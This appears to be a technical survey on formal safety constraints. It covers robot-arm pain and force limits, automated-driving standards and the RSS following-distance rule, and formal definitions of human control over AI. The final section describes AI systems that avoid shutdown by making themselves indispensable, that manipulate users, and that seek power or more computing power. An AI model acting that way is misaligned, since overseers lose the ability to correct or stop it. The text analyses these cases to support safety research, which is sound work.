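The 2025 edition also drops the term "collaborative robot". Only an application can be collaborative, and an application includes the workpiece and the program as well as the robot. A gentle arm holding a knife is a different application from the same arm holding a sponge. For the glue nozzle, Hartmann and colleagues note a new reference to ISO 13732, a separate standard on hot and cold surfaces. Its burn thresholds depend on the surface material and the duration of contact as well as on temperature, so a single T_max is a simplification.

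### A hundred volunteers and a plunger

The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz. Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014), in *Kollaborierende Roboter*, tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 worked in the metal industry. A machine pressed a square plunger with rounded edges, about 1.9 square centimetres in area, against 29 points on the body. At most points the force grew by 5 newtons per second. Participants pressed a button when the feeling of pressure turned into barely noticeable pain, and the plunger withdrew. The researchers repeated this three times at each point and used a pressure-sensitive film to estimate the peak pressure under the plunger. (They did not press on the chest muscle of women.)

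The thresholds varied widely, mostly because of differences between participants rather than the instrument or the examiner. At the chewing muscle the median was 15 newtons, and the middle 80% of participants ranged from 9 to 26. At the tip of the index finger the median was 58 newtons, and the middle 80% ranged from 35 to 102. Women had lower thresholds than men, metalworkers tended to have higher ones than other participants, and age made little difference. In 12,047 measurements the researchers found 16 small bruises, on 10 people, and none appeared in the first round. The researchers concluded that the thresholds were a safe limit for clamping in healthy people.

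The study accepted only healthy volunteers. It excluded anyone who was pregnant, had a clotting disorder, osteoporosis with weakened bones, a skin disease or chronic pain, or took painkillers or blood thinners. The researchers turned away 11 volunteers at screening, including people with diabetes or a history of breast cancer. Some people declined to take part because they were afraid of pain. The researchers also did not test the eyes, the larynx or the female breast, for medical reasons or because of their sensitivity, or the feet, because workers wear safety shoes. Muttray and colleagues warn against simply applying the results to people who are ill, but some factory workers who come into contact with robots have conditions that the study excluded, such as diabetes.

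Setting a limit from these measurements also requires choosing a percentile. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han et al., 2022) follows ISO/TS 15066 in taking the third quartile as the representative value. About three quarters of participants would feel pain at that load, because their thresholds are lower. In the paper's tests, participants began to feel pain at loads below the ISO limits but could bear loads above them. Very few had even minor bruises afterwards. The limits thus seem to prevent injury in healthy adults reasonably well, but pain less well.

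The force limits, by contrast, began as reference values that the German accident insurers set by searching the literature and databases for injuries. The research institute Fraunhofer IFF (2021) later tested more than 100 people with a pendulum and a pressing device, and calculated force and pressure limits for all 29 locations in both kinds of contact. In a presentation, Fraunhofer IFF separates the values in ISO/TS 15066 that volunteer studies have verified from unverified ones taken from the literature. Anyone who uses the table should know which kind each value is, but both kinds appear as constants in a proof.

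### From force to speed

A controller can set a robot's speed before a collision but not the force of the impact, so engineers need to convert force limits into speed limits. Zanella and colleagues set out the derivation behind ISO/TS 15066. It treats the robot and the body part as two masses, m_R and m_H, connected by a spring of stiffness k that represents the soft tissue.

The robot moves at speed v and the body part is at rest. At the moment of greatest compression both move at the same speed, which conservation of momentum fixes at m_R v / (m_R + m_H). The kinetic energy that has disappeared by then is

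½ μ v², with μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

where μ is called the reduced mass. This energy is now in the spring. A spring that pushes back with force F stores F²/2k, so setting the two energies equal gives

v = F / √(kμ)

If F is the highest permissible force, v is the highest permissible speed. The calculation ends at maximum compression, so the result doesn't depend on whether the robot and the body part then bounce apart or move on together.

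*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the force limits, stiffnesses and body masses. Suppose the robot arm has an effective mass of 15 kilograms. ISO/TS 15066 estimates effective mass as the load plus half the mass of the moving parts, so the arm could have 20 kilograms of moving parts and carry 5 kilograms.

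For the hand, the force limit is 140 newtons, which doubles to 280 for a transient contact. The stiffness is 75 newtons per millimetre (75,000 newtons per metre), and the effective mass is 0.6 kilograms. The reduced mass is 15 × 0.6 / 15.6 ≈ 0.577 kilograms, and the speed limit is 280 / √(75,000 × 0.577) ≈ 1.35 metres per second. The chest has the same force limit and is less stiff, but its effective mass is 40 kilograms, so it recoils more slowly and its speed limit is 0.54 metres per second.

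| Body part | Quasi-static force limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Speed limit, free to recoil (m/s) | Speed limit, clamped (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 140 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.35 | 0.13 |
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 40 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Face | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The values for the face use the undoubled force and only illustrate the formula, because ISO/TS 15066 does not allow any impact to the head, according to Fraunhofer IFF. The last column treats the body part as immovable, so μ equals the full 15 kilograms.

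The arm's original rule allows 0.25 metres per second when the person is within 0.5 metres. That is well within the limits for a free hand or chest, but about twice the limit for a face or a clamped hand. With only d and v in the model, the rule can't set separate limits for different body parts, such as 1.35 metres per second for a free hand and 0.54 for a chest. Its author has to either apply the lowest limit to every contact or add a variable for the body part, for example by splitting d into several distances.

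Zanella and colleagues calculated how much a robot arm's speed limit falls when there is no information about which body part it may hit or whether that part is clamped. For a Franka Emika Panda, a light arm with an effective mass of about 5.5 kilograms by the ISO estimate, the average limit for an unclamped hand was 2.2 metres per second when they computed the effective mass separately for each posture and direction. Without that information, the limit has to be set for a clamped face, which lowers it to 0.10 metres per second, about 5% of the first figure.

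The v in the formula is also a relative speed. If a person walks into a stationary arm at 1.6 metres per second, the impact exceeds the chest limit. The arm cannot control the person's speed, so a constraint on relative speed would be unenforceable, as the first version of the nozzle constraint was. An enforceable rule can limit only the arm's contribution to that speed, so it cannot guarantee that the force stays within the limit.

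### Where the limits may be too lax

The 2025 edition kept the force and pressure values of 2016, despite newer experiments. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (Han et al., 2024) supports the doubling for impacts, reporting that an impact typically starts to hurt at about twice the force at which pinching does. Its own trial is narrow, though, covering two body locations and 37 adults aged 19 to 32.

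Clamping is a more serious problem. For a clamped body part, ISO/TS 15066 lowers the permissible force but keeps the same effective mass, as if the part could still recoil. For the hand and the 15-kilogram arm, this gives 140 / √(75,000 × 0.577) ≈ 0.67 metres per second. If the hand is against the bench and cannot move, the formula with an immovable hand gives 0.13 metres per second, about a fifth as much. Zanella and colleagues found the largest gaps of this kind for the neck, hands and arms, and conclude that the ISO method may underestimate the risk. Their argument is mechanical and uses no new injury data, but it seems right, because a hand pressed against a bench cannot recoil.

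The ISO estimate of the robot's effective mass can also be wrong, because the true value changes with the arm's posture and the direction of impact. The estimate is often too high, which makes the robot move more slowly than necessary, but in some postures it is too low, and a controller that relies on it will move the robot too fast.

This method is even harder to apply to humanoid robots. Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO 10218-2:2025 excludes the integration of robots into mobile platforms, and ISO (2025) excludes places open to the public or to adults who are not working there, so a humanoid in a shop is outside that scope. An arm bolted to a bench can stop when it loses power, but a humanoid falls over. If a rigid pole 1.7 metres tall tips over from upright, its top hits the floor at about 7 metres per second, more than ten times the chest limit above. A limit on commanded speed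 does not cover a fall, so the specification would need variables for balance and for who is standing within reach.

### Which other harms have a dose

The method worked for these injuries because they have a physical cause, instruments can measure the dose, and researchers can repeat the test. Several other harms at the bench meet the same conditions, including burns and hearing loss. Hearing loss depends on the noise level and the hours of exposure. ISO leaves noise out of its robot standard, but workplace regulators already set daily limits for it.

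The method also applies to harms that are not physical. The Mainz study measured a feeling, and Muttray and colleagues say that force and pressure are surrogates for human sensations. Researchers could study fear of a fast-moving arm similarly, by varying its speed and distance and asking volunteers to press a button when they become uneasy. This would produce a limit on variables that the model already has. Even a poor measure can be useful, as HIC was despite having no term for rotation.

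Pain thresholds can rise after repeated pain, which may be one reason why metalworkers had higher ones. If workers become used to a frightening arm, the measured threshold rises, and it is debatable whether the harm has gone or people have merely stopped reporting it. The effects of repeated contact can also accumulate and cause injury. The bruises in Mainz appeared only from the second round of measurements, so a rule that checks each contact separately would miss them. The model would need a variable that records earlier contacts.

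The method suits deception, loss of privacy and loss of human control much less well. Counting sentences or images does not give a dose, because the same sentence can mislead one listener and inform another, and a camera image that is harmless on the arm's own computer can be harmful in an employer's files. Loss of control over a powerful AI system may happen only once, so nobody can fit a risk curve to repeated trials. People also respond to what a system does, whereas a skull's breaking point stays the same when a car maker designs for it. A system that optimises against a proxy can find the cases that the proxy misses.

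Regulators could improve the crude early limits on head injury because hospitals and police recorded deaths and fractures independently of the dummies. NHTSA could learn, for example, that heads were hitting pillars that the dummy rarely touched. Advocates of extending the method can cite this improvement as a precedent, but manipulation and gradual loss of control often have no such independent record, so a limit could stay wrong for years while every test shows compliance. It therefore seems reasonable to extend numerical thresholds to harms that somebody can count without the proxy, and to be much more reluctant elsewhere.

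## Shared scenario and hazard vocabularies in automated driving

A workshop with one robot arm can quickly settle what d means, but a self-driving car involves many more parties. Separate firms supply its cameras, brakes and simulation software, and authorities in each country decide whether it may use their roads. Their evidence can be combined only if they mean the same things by words such as "pedestrian" and "heavy rain". Over the past decade the industry has therefore developed shared vocabularies for roads, road users, manoeuvres and hazards.

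*Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr et al., 2022) gives an example from a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The case may show that a detector misses acceptably few pedestrians, but the miss rate depends on whom the labellers of the test images counted as pedestrians. If they left out people on kick scooters and the hazard analysis includes them, the argument has a gap that nobody would notice from either document alone.

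### The operational design domain and its layers

An operational design domain (ODD) is the conditions in which an automated vehicle can operate safely, including weather and infrastructure, according to the University of Warwick's *Autonomous vehicle safety standard concept enables tests needed to be road ready*. For example, an ODD might be city streets with a 50 km/h speed limit, in daylight, with less than 10 millimetres of rain an hour.

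In a formal specification, the operational design domain (ODD) is the premise of the safety claim, which states that the car keeps the safety rules whenever conditions are within the ODD. A manufacturer can make this claim easier to prove by narrowing the ODD, but the car can then operate on fewer days. The claim doesn't apply outside the ODD, so the car also has to detect when it is about to leave the ODD.

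To list conditions systematically, many engineers use a six-layer model from PEGASUS, a German research project. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (2020) extended it from highways to cities. The urban version has these layers:

| Layer | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road network and traffic guidance objects | A lane, a stop sign |
| 2 | Roadside structures | A kindergarten |
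| 3 | Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Roadworks |
| 4 | Dynamic objects | A cyclist |
| 5 | Environmental conditions | Rain |
| 6 | Digital information | A radio message between cars |

Even this model has two versions, which define layer 2 differently. In the PEGASUS version, as *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) summarises it, layer 2 holds traffic infrastructure. The urban version moved signs to layer 1 so that layer 2 could hold buildings. An engineer who asks a supplier for "all layer 2 objects" may therefore get traffic signs or buildings, depending on which version the supplier follows.

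### The main standards

ISO 34503, published in 2023, provides a vocabulary for describing an ODD. It arranges the terms in a hierarchy under scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, so that two manufacturers who exclude roundabouts can use the same term for them.

OpenODD is a standard for writing ODDs in a form software can read. ASAM, a German standards body for the car industry, published version 1.0.0 in April 2025 (ASAM, 2025). It consists of a data model, rules for including or excluding conditions, and several file formats, so an engineer can convert an ODD from a structured text file to a spreadsheet. It also covers the "current operational domain", the conditions around a car, so that these can be compared with the conditions the ODD permits.

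OpenSCENARIO describes what happens on the road, such as a car cutting in, and is two standards. OpenSCENARIO XML is a file format for specific manoeuvres in driving simulators, and ASAM (2026) released version 1.4.0 in May. OpenSCENARIO DSL is a programming-style language that can also describe whole classes of scenario, and ASAM released version 2.2.0 in March. ASAM had planned to merge the two by the end of 2024 but instead split them into separately numbered standards, and its *Backward compatibility* describes them as incompatible.

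OpenXOntology is meant to provide common definitions underlying all of these, but ASAM still lists it as a concept. ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights* lists its six groups of terms, which separate traffic signs from roads, as PEGASUS did.

Regulators have agreed on rules that make shared terms more important. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor it after deployment. The vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. The vote covered a Global Technical Regulation and a draft UN Regulation, No. 185. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's parties of the draft on 30 July, and it will take effect after six months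 unless more than a fifth of them object.

Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe the new rules as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. An inspector can't assess a safety case without knowing what its terms mean, whereas a braking test requires little agreement with the manufacturer. The UN working group has therefore drafted a guidance document that explains, among other things, how to define an ODD. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the document is meant to harmonise how manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the requirements.

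### From low sun to a following distance

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by broken hardware and faulty software. The newer ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers car accidents in which every part works as designed, as happened with the Mars Polar Lander. Its term "triggering condition" means a condition in a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour.

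Suppose low sun shines into a car's camera. The camera still works, but the car takes one second longer than usual to recognise that the vehicle ahead is braking. The low sun is the triggering condition, and the hazard is that the car follows too closely to stop in time. To turn this hazard into a constraint, an analyst needs a number for "too closely".

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. They observe that no car can rule out every accident. A car boxed in on a highway can do nothing if its neighbours swerve into it, and avoiding such positions altogether "amounts to staying in the parking lot". RSS therefore formalises the legal idea of a duty of care by requiring that a car never cause an accident, given reasonable assumptions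 about what others will do.

For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

d_min = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max))

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during the response time and then brakes at b_min or harder. The front car brakes at b_max at most. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

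The formula needs only the two stopping distances because b_max is greater than b_min. Once the two cars have the same speed, the front car slows faster, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

When the gap falls below d_min, the rule allows the rear car to accelerate by at most a for ρ seconds, then requires it to brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The rule does not require the gap to stay above d_min at all times, which would be unenforceable because another driver can cut in. The safety proof is by induction over time. Before the rear car can hit the front one, the gap has to fall through d_min, and at that moment there is just enough room for the required response. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises this part of RSS in the theorem prover KeYmaera X and proves that no collision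 occurs. Its translation into Python preserves the proof.

Intel's *Parameter Discussion* suggests starting values for software that implements RSS: ρ = 1 second, a = 3.5, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. With both cars at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), the formula gives 13.9 + 1.8 + 37.8 − 12.1 ≈ 41.4 metres. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different distances:

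| Assumption | d_min at 50 km/h |
|---|---|
| Intel's starting values | 41.4 m |
| The rear car does not accelerate before braking | 25.9 m |
| Glare lengthens the response time to 2 seconds | 77.3 m |
| The front car brakes at 12 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| The rear car brakes at only 2 m/s², on ice | 79.2 m |

Low sun therefore enters the formula through ρ. The manufacturer can have the car keep 77 metres in such light, improve the sensor, or exclude low sun from the ODD.

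German drivers customarily keep a gap in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, which is 25 metres at 50 km/h. Most of the difference from the 41.4-metre gap comes from the assumption that the rear car might accelerate hard just before it has to brake. Intel considers assuming instead that the rear car accelerates only up to the speed limit, which would reduce the gap to 25.9 metres at 50 km/h in a city.

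Other values are harder to settle. Intel notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 metres per second squared. If the front car brakes this hard while the rear car is 41.4 metres behind and responds as slowly as the rule permits, they collide at about 20 km/h, even though the rear car has obeyed the rule. A higher b_max would prevent this but lengthen every required gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because each is an assumption that drivers may make about one another.

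The formula has no variable for slope, grip, worn brakes or a heavy load. An engineer can account for some of these by adjusting b_min, as the table's last row does for ice, if the car has information about the conditions in advance. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) find the problem especially difficult when conditions change during braking, for example when the front car brakes on dry asphalt and the rear one slides onto ice. They add that allowing for worst-case variability can greatly reduce a car's ability to move in traffic, and that in some situations it still can't guarantee safety.

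Software may also implement less than the theory covers. RSS includes a rule about areas with limited visibility, but Intel's *ad-rss-lib*, a library of RSS checks, lists occlusions as unimplemented in one release.

### Recognising danger in drone recordings

The following-distance formula does not account for a child hidden behind a parked van. Westhofen and colleagues wanted software to recognise such dangers early. The usual measures, such as time to collision, detect danger when a conflict is already close, but a kindergarten at pick-up time raises the risk well before that. The researchers call such factors criticality phenomena, where criticality means the combined risk to everyone involved if the situation continues.

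One ontology of urban traffic, based on the six layers, defines its terms in a logic that a program can reason about. A bicyclist, for instance, is a human who rides a bicycle. The ontology formalises 16 phenomena from a catalogue of about 300, and some of the 16 only roughly. "Misconduct" covers a few clear cases, such as driving at night without lights, so software using the ontology misses the rest. "Road access" for pedestrians and cyclists means being within four metres of a traffic lane, so the software also flags people who are walking past.

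The data came from drone footage of more than 11,500 road users at four intersections in Aachen. The evaluation used 16 short scenarios, about three minutes in total, with 361 road users. Ordinary code calculated the geometry, such as who blocked whose view. A logical reasoner then inferred which phenomena were present in each of 183 scenes, sampled once per second.

The software found 114,922 instances, or 628 per scene. Most involved hidden traffic infrastructure, such as a lane marking behind a car. No safety engineer can investigate 628 findings for every second of traffic, and Westhofen and colleagues question whether the definitions are specific enough. In a separate example, a car braked sharply for a pedestrian who had been hidden by parked vehicles. The software detected that neither could see the other but did not report strong braking, because the car's deceleration was just under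 the threshold of 4.61 metres per second squared.

The study also tested whether occlusion of pedestrians was correlated with intersecting paths. Only eight of 1,386 car-pedestrian pairs had intersecting paths. An occlusion occurred in seven of those eight and in 61% of the other pairs, a correlation of 0.04. Eight cases are too few to establish much, so the study shows that such software can be built and run but provides little evidence so far that it predicts accidents.

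Westhofen and colleagues report extensive use of computing time and memory but give no running times. A busy intersection may contain 280 objects, which at three scenes a second for half a minute makes about 25,000 entries and over 600 million possible pairs. (The paper's count of entries is ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) The main evaluation covered only phenomena that the software can recognise in a single scene. This excluded the paper's own rule for cyclists who ride illegally over a pedestrian crossing, which compares two successive scenes. Westhofen and colleagues consider use in a moving car, with real-time limits and imperfect sensors, an open question.

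### Ranking rules that conflict

A longer list of rules is more likely to contain two that conflict. The engineer could redesign the robot arm's task when it required releasing a finger and holding a heavy part at the same time, but a carmaker can't redesign the streets its cars drive on. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that the self-driving company nuTonomy used for such conflicts.

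A rule in this method is a function that scores how badly each possible outcome violates it, with 0 for full compliance. An outcome is a trajectory of the car and everyone around it. The speed-limit rule, for example, can count the seconds above the limit, and the collision rule can measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A rulebook ranks the rules. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranked rule less.

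Suppose an obstacle appears ahead and the car cannot stop in time. If "do not collide" ranks above "do not cross a double line", the car crosses the line. If another car is oncoming in the other lane, both options end in a collision, and the result depends on how the rulebook ranks collisions.

In a test, Censi and colleagues gave a planner false data showing that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and were moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed 12.9 metres to stop. When the rulebook counted all collisions equally, the planner swerved into the other lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the vehicle at a lower speed. When the rulebook gave priority to avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault, the planner stayed in its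 lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way, at a higher speed. Censi and colleagues argue that national and global regulations, rather than engineers, should set priorities concerning safety and liability, after public debate.

A rulebook can leave some rules unranked. If neither "keep clear of obstacles" nor "stay in the lane" has priority, a manufacturer can choose whether its car passes close to a parked van or crosses the lane boundary. This flexibility also weakens what a proof can establish, because a planner that follows a rulebook perfectly always picks one of the best available outcomes, which may be a crash.

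nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimate that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including "do not scare farm animals", would take about 200. Additions are easy only at the bottom. A new rule below all the others settles ties and leaves earlier preferences intact, but one higher up can reverse them. A newly discovered danger to people would rarely belong at the bottom.

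### What agreed terms can and cannot do

The clearest benefit of shared terms is that they let people compare evidence. If two manufacturers report following distances for the same ρ and b_max, a regulator can tell which car keeps more room. Shared terms also save work. Censi and colleagues propose an international base rulebook to which each country adds its own rules, and Westhofen and colleagues convert recordings from drones, test cars and fixed cameras into one format. A common list also makes some gaps visible, because an engineer can go through the six layers and check whether the hazard analysis covers, for example, roadworks.

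An engineer cannot use this method to find a condition missing from the list. Westhofen and colleagues argue that a catalogue of phenomena can become complete, because each traffic conflict that nobody can explain leads to a new entry and such conflicts become rarer. The argument works only if there are finitely many phenomena and each leaves traces in the data. But they describe city traffic as open, with new kinds of road user appearing without notice. A low number of unexplained conflicts in last year's recordings is therefore weak evidence that the catalogue covers what a vehicle sold next year will encounter.

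Their choice of logic helps with part of this problem. If the sensors fail to recognise someone in a carnival costume, the reasoner treats it as unknown whether the road is empty, so a cautious planner can slow down. A controller that treats "no pedestrian detected" as "no pedestrian" would drive on.

People can also use the same term but define it differently. Westhofen and colleagues' ontology defines heavy rain as at least 10 millimetres an hour. If a simulator's programmer used 4 instead, most of its "heavy rain" tests could fall below the ontology's threshold. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) warns that perception software, simulators, monitors and safety cases may each contain a different interpretation of the operating limits. Zou adds that a learned world model can predict well and still leave out the assumptions and causal relations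 that a safety argument needs. A model trained on data from drivers who slow down in fog might learn that few accidents happen in fog, and it would be dangerous to rely on that for a car that does not slow down.

*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and four co-authors, 2026) proposes a single machine-checkable model that combines logical constraints, probabilities and causal relations, and illustrates it by deriving safety requirements for autonomous driving. In the fog example, such a model would represent speed as a cause of accidents separate from visibility, so an engineer could ask what happens if visibility falls and speed does not. A single model would also leave fewer places where "heavy rain" could be defined differently, though people would still have to choose the model's variables.

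Revising a shared vocabulary takes longer than revising a private one. ASAM published a concept paper for OpenODD in 2020 and the finished standard five years later. ASAM's *Overview* of a proposed new process lists long intervals between releases and excessive review times among the problems to solve. A manufacturer that discovers a new triggering condition can add it to its own model within days, but until the standard changes, other companies may not have a term for it. The UN forum had more to revise. Along with the new driving rules, it amended about 90 existing regulations, according to UN News, partly so that they would apply to vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

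## Loss of human control as a condition on what people can still do

A force limit or a following distance constrains what actually happens, but control also depends on what would happen if somebody chose differently. A robot arm with a broken stop button can work all day without hurting anyone, and nobody may find out that the button is broken. A specification that rules out loss of control therefore has to describe what people can still do in each state, including things they never try.

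### What the official definitions contain

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as a situation in which nobody any longer controls one or more general-purpose AI systems, and regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition instead used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still uses. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

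These texts leave several choices to whoever writes a formal version. The writer has to list the people whose actions count as control, because under a literal reading an arm that a thief steers over the internet is still under someone's control. The writer also has to decide what those people must be able to do. A person who can stop the arm but can't change its program has only one of the three abilities in the EU code. The definitions also give no time limit. Few engineers would worry if the arm ignored the stop button for half a second while it finished a movement, but they would worry if it did so for an hour.

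The author also has to decide what counts as regaining control. Suppose the button fails, and the only other way to stop the arm is to cut power to the building, which would spoil €50,000 of food in a cold store next door. Somebody has to set a limit to determine whether this is "extremely costly". "Impossible" needs no such limit, because it means that no sequence of human actions leads back to control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its classification of incidents on this distinction.

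Whether the older wording, "no clear path", applies depends on what people know. If only a retired engineer remembers where the arm's circuit breaker is, there is an easy way to regain control, but it isn't clear to anyone in the workshop. To represent this case, a model needs a variable for people's knowledge.

The texts also differ on causes. The 2026 safety report concentrates on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, and distinguishes it from passive loss, in which people come to rely on AI too heavily. The Singapore Consensus covers both. A condition on what people can still do also covers both, if the model has the right variables. For example, if the workers forget how to assemble parts by hand, they lose an option even though the arm did not take it away. A model without a variable for skill would not show this loss.

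### Whether people can still stop the system

The simplest formal condition is that people can always bring the system to a safe stop. TLA+ cannot express this, as Wayne pointed out, but computation tree logic can, because its formulas can refer to the different ways a trajectory might continue:

AG EF stopped

AG means "in every reachable state", and EF means "some continuation leads to". This formula is too weak to express human control, because the continuation may depend on what the arm does. If the model allows the arm either to stop or to carry on when the person presses the button, the formula is true even if the arm would always carry on.

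A stronger version treats the person and the arm as opponents in a game, which a verifier can solve backwards from Z₀, the set of safe stopped states. Z₁ contains Z₀ and every state in which the person has an action that leads to Z₀ whatever the arm does. Z₂ extends Z₁ in the same way, and Z₃ extends Z₂. The rule "always, the state is in Z₃" means that the person can force a safe stop within three steps at any time. If a step lasts 0.1 seconds, the deadline is 0.3 seconds. The model needs variables for the arm's motion, the condition of the button, the person's distance from it, and anything that makes a stop unsafe, such as a finger in the gripper.

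This condition assumes that people know which action to take. Suppose the arm stops only after somebody types a four-digit code. In every state some code works, so the verifier finds a winning action, but a person who doesn't know the code has a one-in-10,000 chance of guessing it. A verifier can account for this by allowing a person's action to depend only on what they can observe. Even then, a proof that people can still stop the system may not carry over from a coarse model to a more detailed one.

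### A stop button that isn't worth pressing

Suppose the arm is assembling an order, and the person dislikes the quality of its work. Under a policy called "keep", the hand tools and the drawings stay on the bench. Under a policy called "clear", the arm puts them in a cabinet that opens only while the arm is running. The button works under both policies. If the person doesn't press it, the arm finishes the order. If they do, the arm stays off, and they choose among the remaining options.

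| How the order ends | Value to the person | Possible under "keep" | Possible under "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm finishes it | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| The person finishes it by hand | 3 | Yes | No |
| Another workshop finishes it | 2 | Yes | No |
| Nobody finishes it | −5 | Yes | Yes |

Under "keep", the person can stop the arm and finish the order by hand, which raises the value from 1 to 3. Under "clear", stopping the arm lowers the value from 1 to −5, so the person has no good reason to press the stop button, even though it still works. The reachability condition doesn't distinguish the two policies, because the person can force a stop in one step under either. If the model's states don't include where the tools and drawings are, no other condition on those states can do so either.

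### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, ask for more than a working button. In their model, the AI system first makes a decision that may influence the person's request, H. After the request, it makes a second decision, which may be to obey or to disobey. The variable S records whether the system has shut down, including any other AI systems it has created, and U is the value of the outcome to the person. For both H and S, 0 stands for shutdown. Carey and Everitt call a system "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

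- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. An intervention that makes the person request shutdown always leads to shutdown.
- Vigilance: the system ensures that the person requests shutdown whenever, given the information they have, shutting down has a higher expected value than continuing.
- Caution: E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. The expected value if the system shuts down is at least 0, which stands for a neutral level.

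Together these conditions guarantee that the system's expected value to the person is at least 0. When shutdown is better, a vigilant person requests it and an obedient system complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good. The expected value is therefore no lower than that of always shutting down, which is at least 0 by the caution condition.

Carey and Everitt added the caution condition because a system could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, as the arm does under "clear". The arm is obedient, and a vigilant person has no reason to press the button. But stopping the arm is worth −5, so the policy fails this condition. Under "keep", stopping it is worth 3, so the policy passes.

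This result depends on where the author sets the zero point. If the author treats an unfinished order as neutral and adds 5 to every value, a stop under "clear" is worth 0 and the policy passes. The causal definition of harm depends on its default utility in a similar way.

Non-obstruction, a related condition, requires that people do at least as well with the system as they would by shutting it down, even if their wishes change. Carey and Everitt prove that this is equivalent to obedience and vigilance, provided the change in wishes doesn't make people less vigilant. The "clear" policy therefore passes, since non-obstruction doesn't require caution. A system that disobeys but guesses well fails. In their example, a chatbot manipulates a user and then does the opposite of what the user requests, yet always shuts down when that is best for the user. If the user comes to care only about being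 obeyed, the chatbot's expected value falls to −1, compared with 0 for shutdown.

The conditions require variables that are hard to obtain. Vigilance and caution depend on U, and Carey and Everitt concede that a designer who knew a person's true values could simply build a system to maximise them. They suggest approximations, such as favouring actions with small or reversible effects. Obedience doesn't depend on U, but it requires a definition of shutdown. Shutdown is hard to define for a system that runs an electricity network, where a sudden stop may be dangerous, or for one that has passed its work to other AI systems.

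Vigilance rules out deception that would keep people from requesting a shutdown they need, but it doesn't rule out all manipulation. In another of their examples, a system cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person need not request shutdown, because the benefits outweigh the manipulation.

### Measuring how much people can still bring about

Other researchers measure how many different outcomes a person could bring about, without relying on what that person wants. Salge, Glackin and Polani's *Empowerment* (2013) defines empowerment as the channel capacity from an agent's actions to what its sensors register later. If the sensors show the whole state, this is

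E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, S′ is the later state, and p(a) is a probability distribution over the actions. The mutual information I(A; S′) is the average number of bits of information the later state gives about the action. If each action has only one possible result, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. The person at the bench can bring about four endings under "keep" and two under "clear", so their empowerment is 2 bits and 1 bit respectively.

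Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure power by how well an agent could pursue a random goal. Their definition is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R is a randomly drawn reward function that gives each state a reward. V* is the highest total reward the agent can expect from state s, with rewards t steps later multiplied by γ^t for some γ between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot influence the state it is already in, and the factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If γ is close to 1 and rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, only the ending's reward matters at the bench. The best reward among n endings averages n/(n + 1), so POWER is 0.80 under "keep" (n = 4) and 0.67 under "clear" (n = 2).

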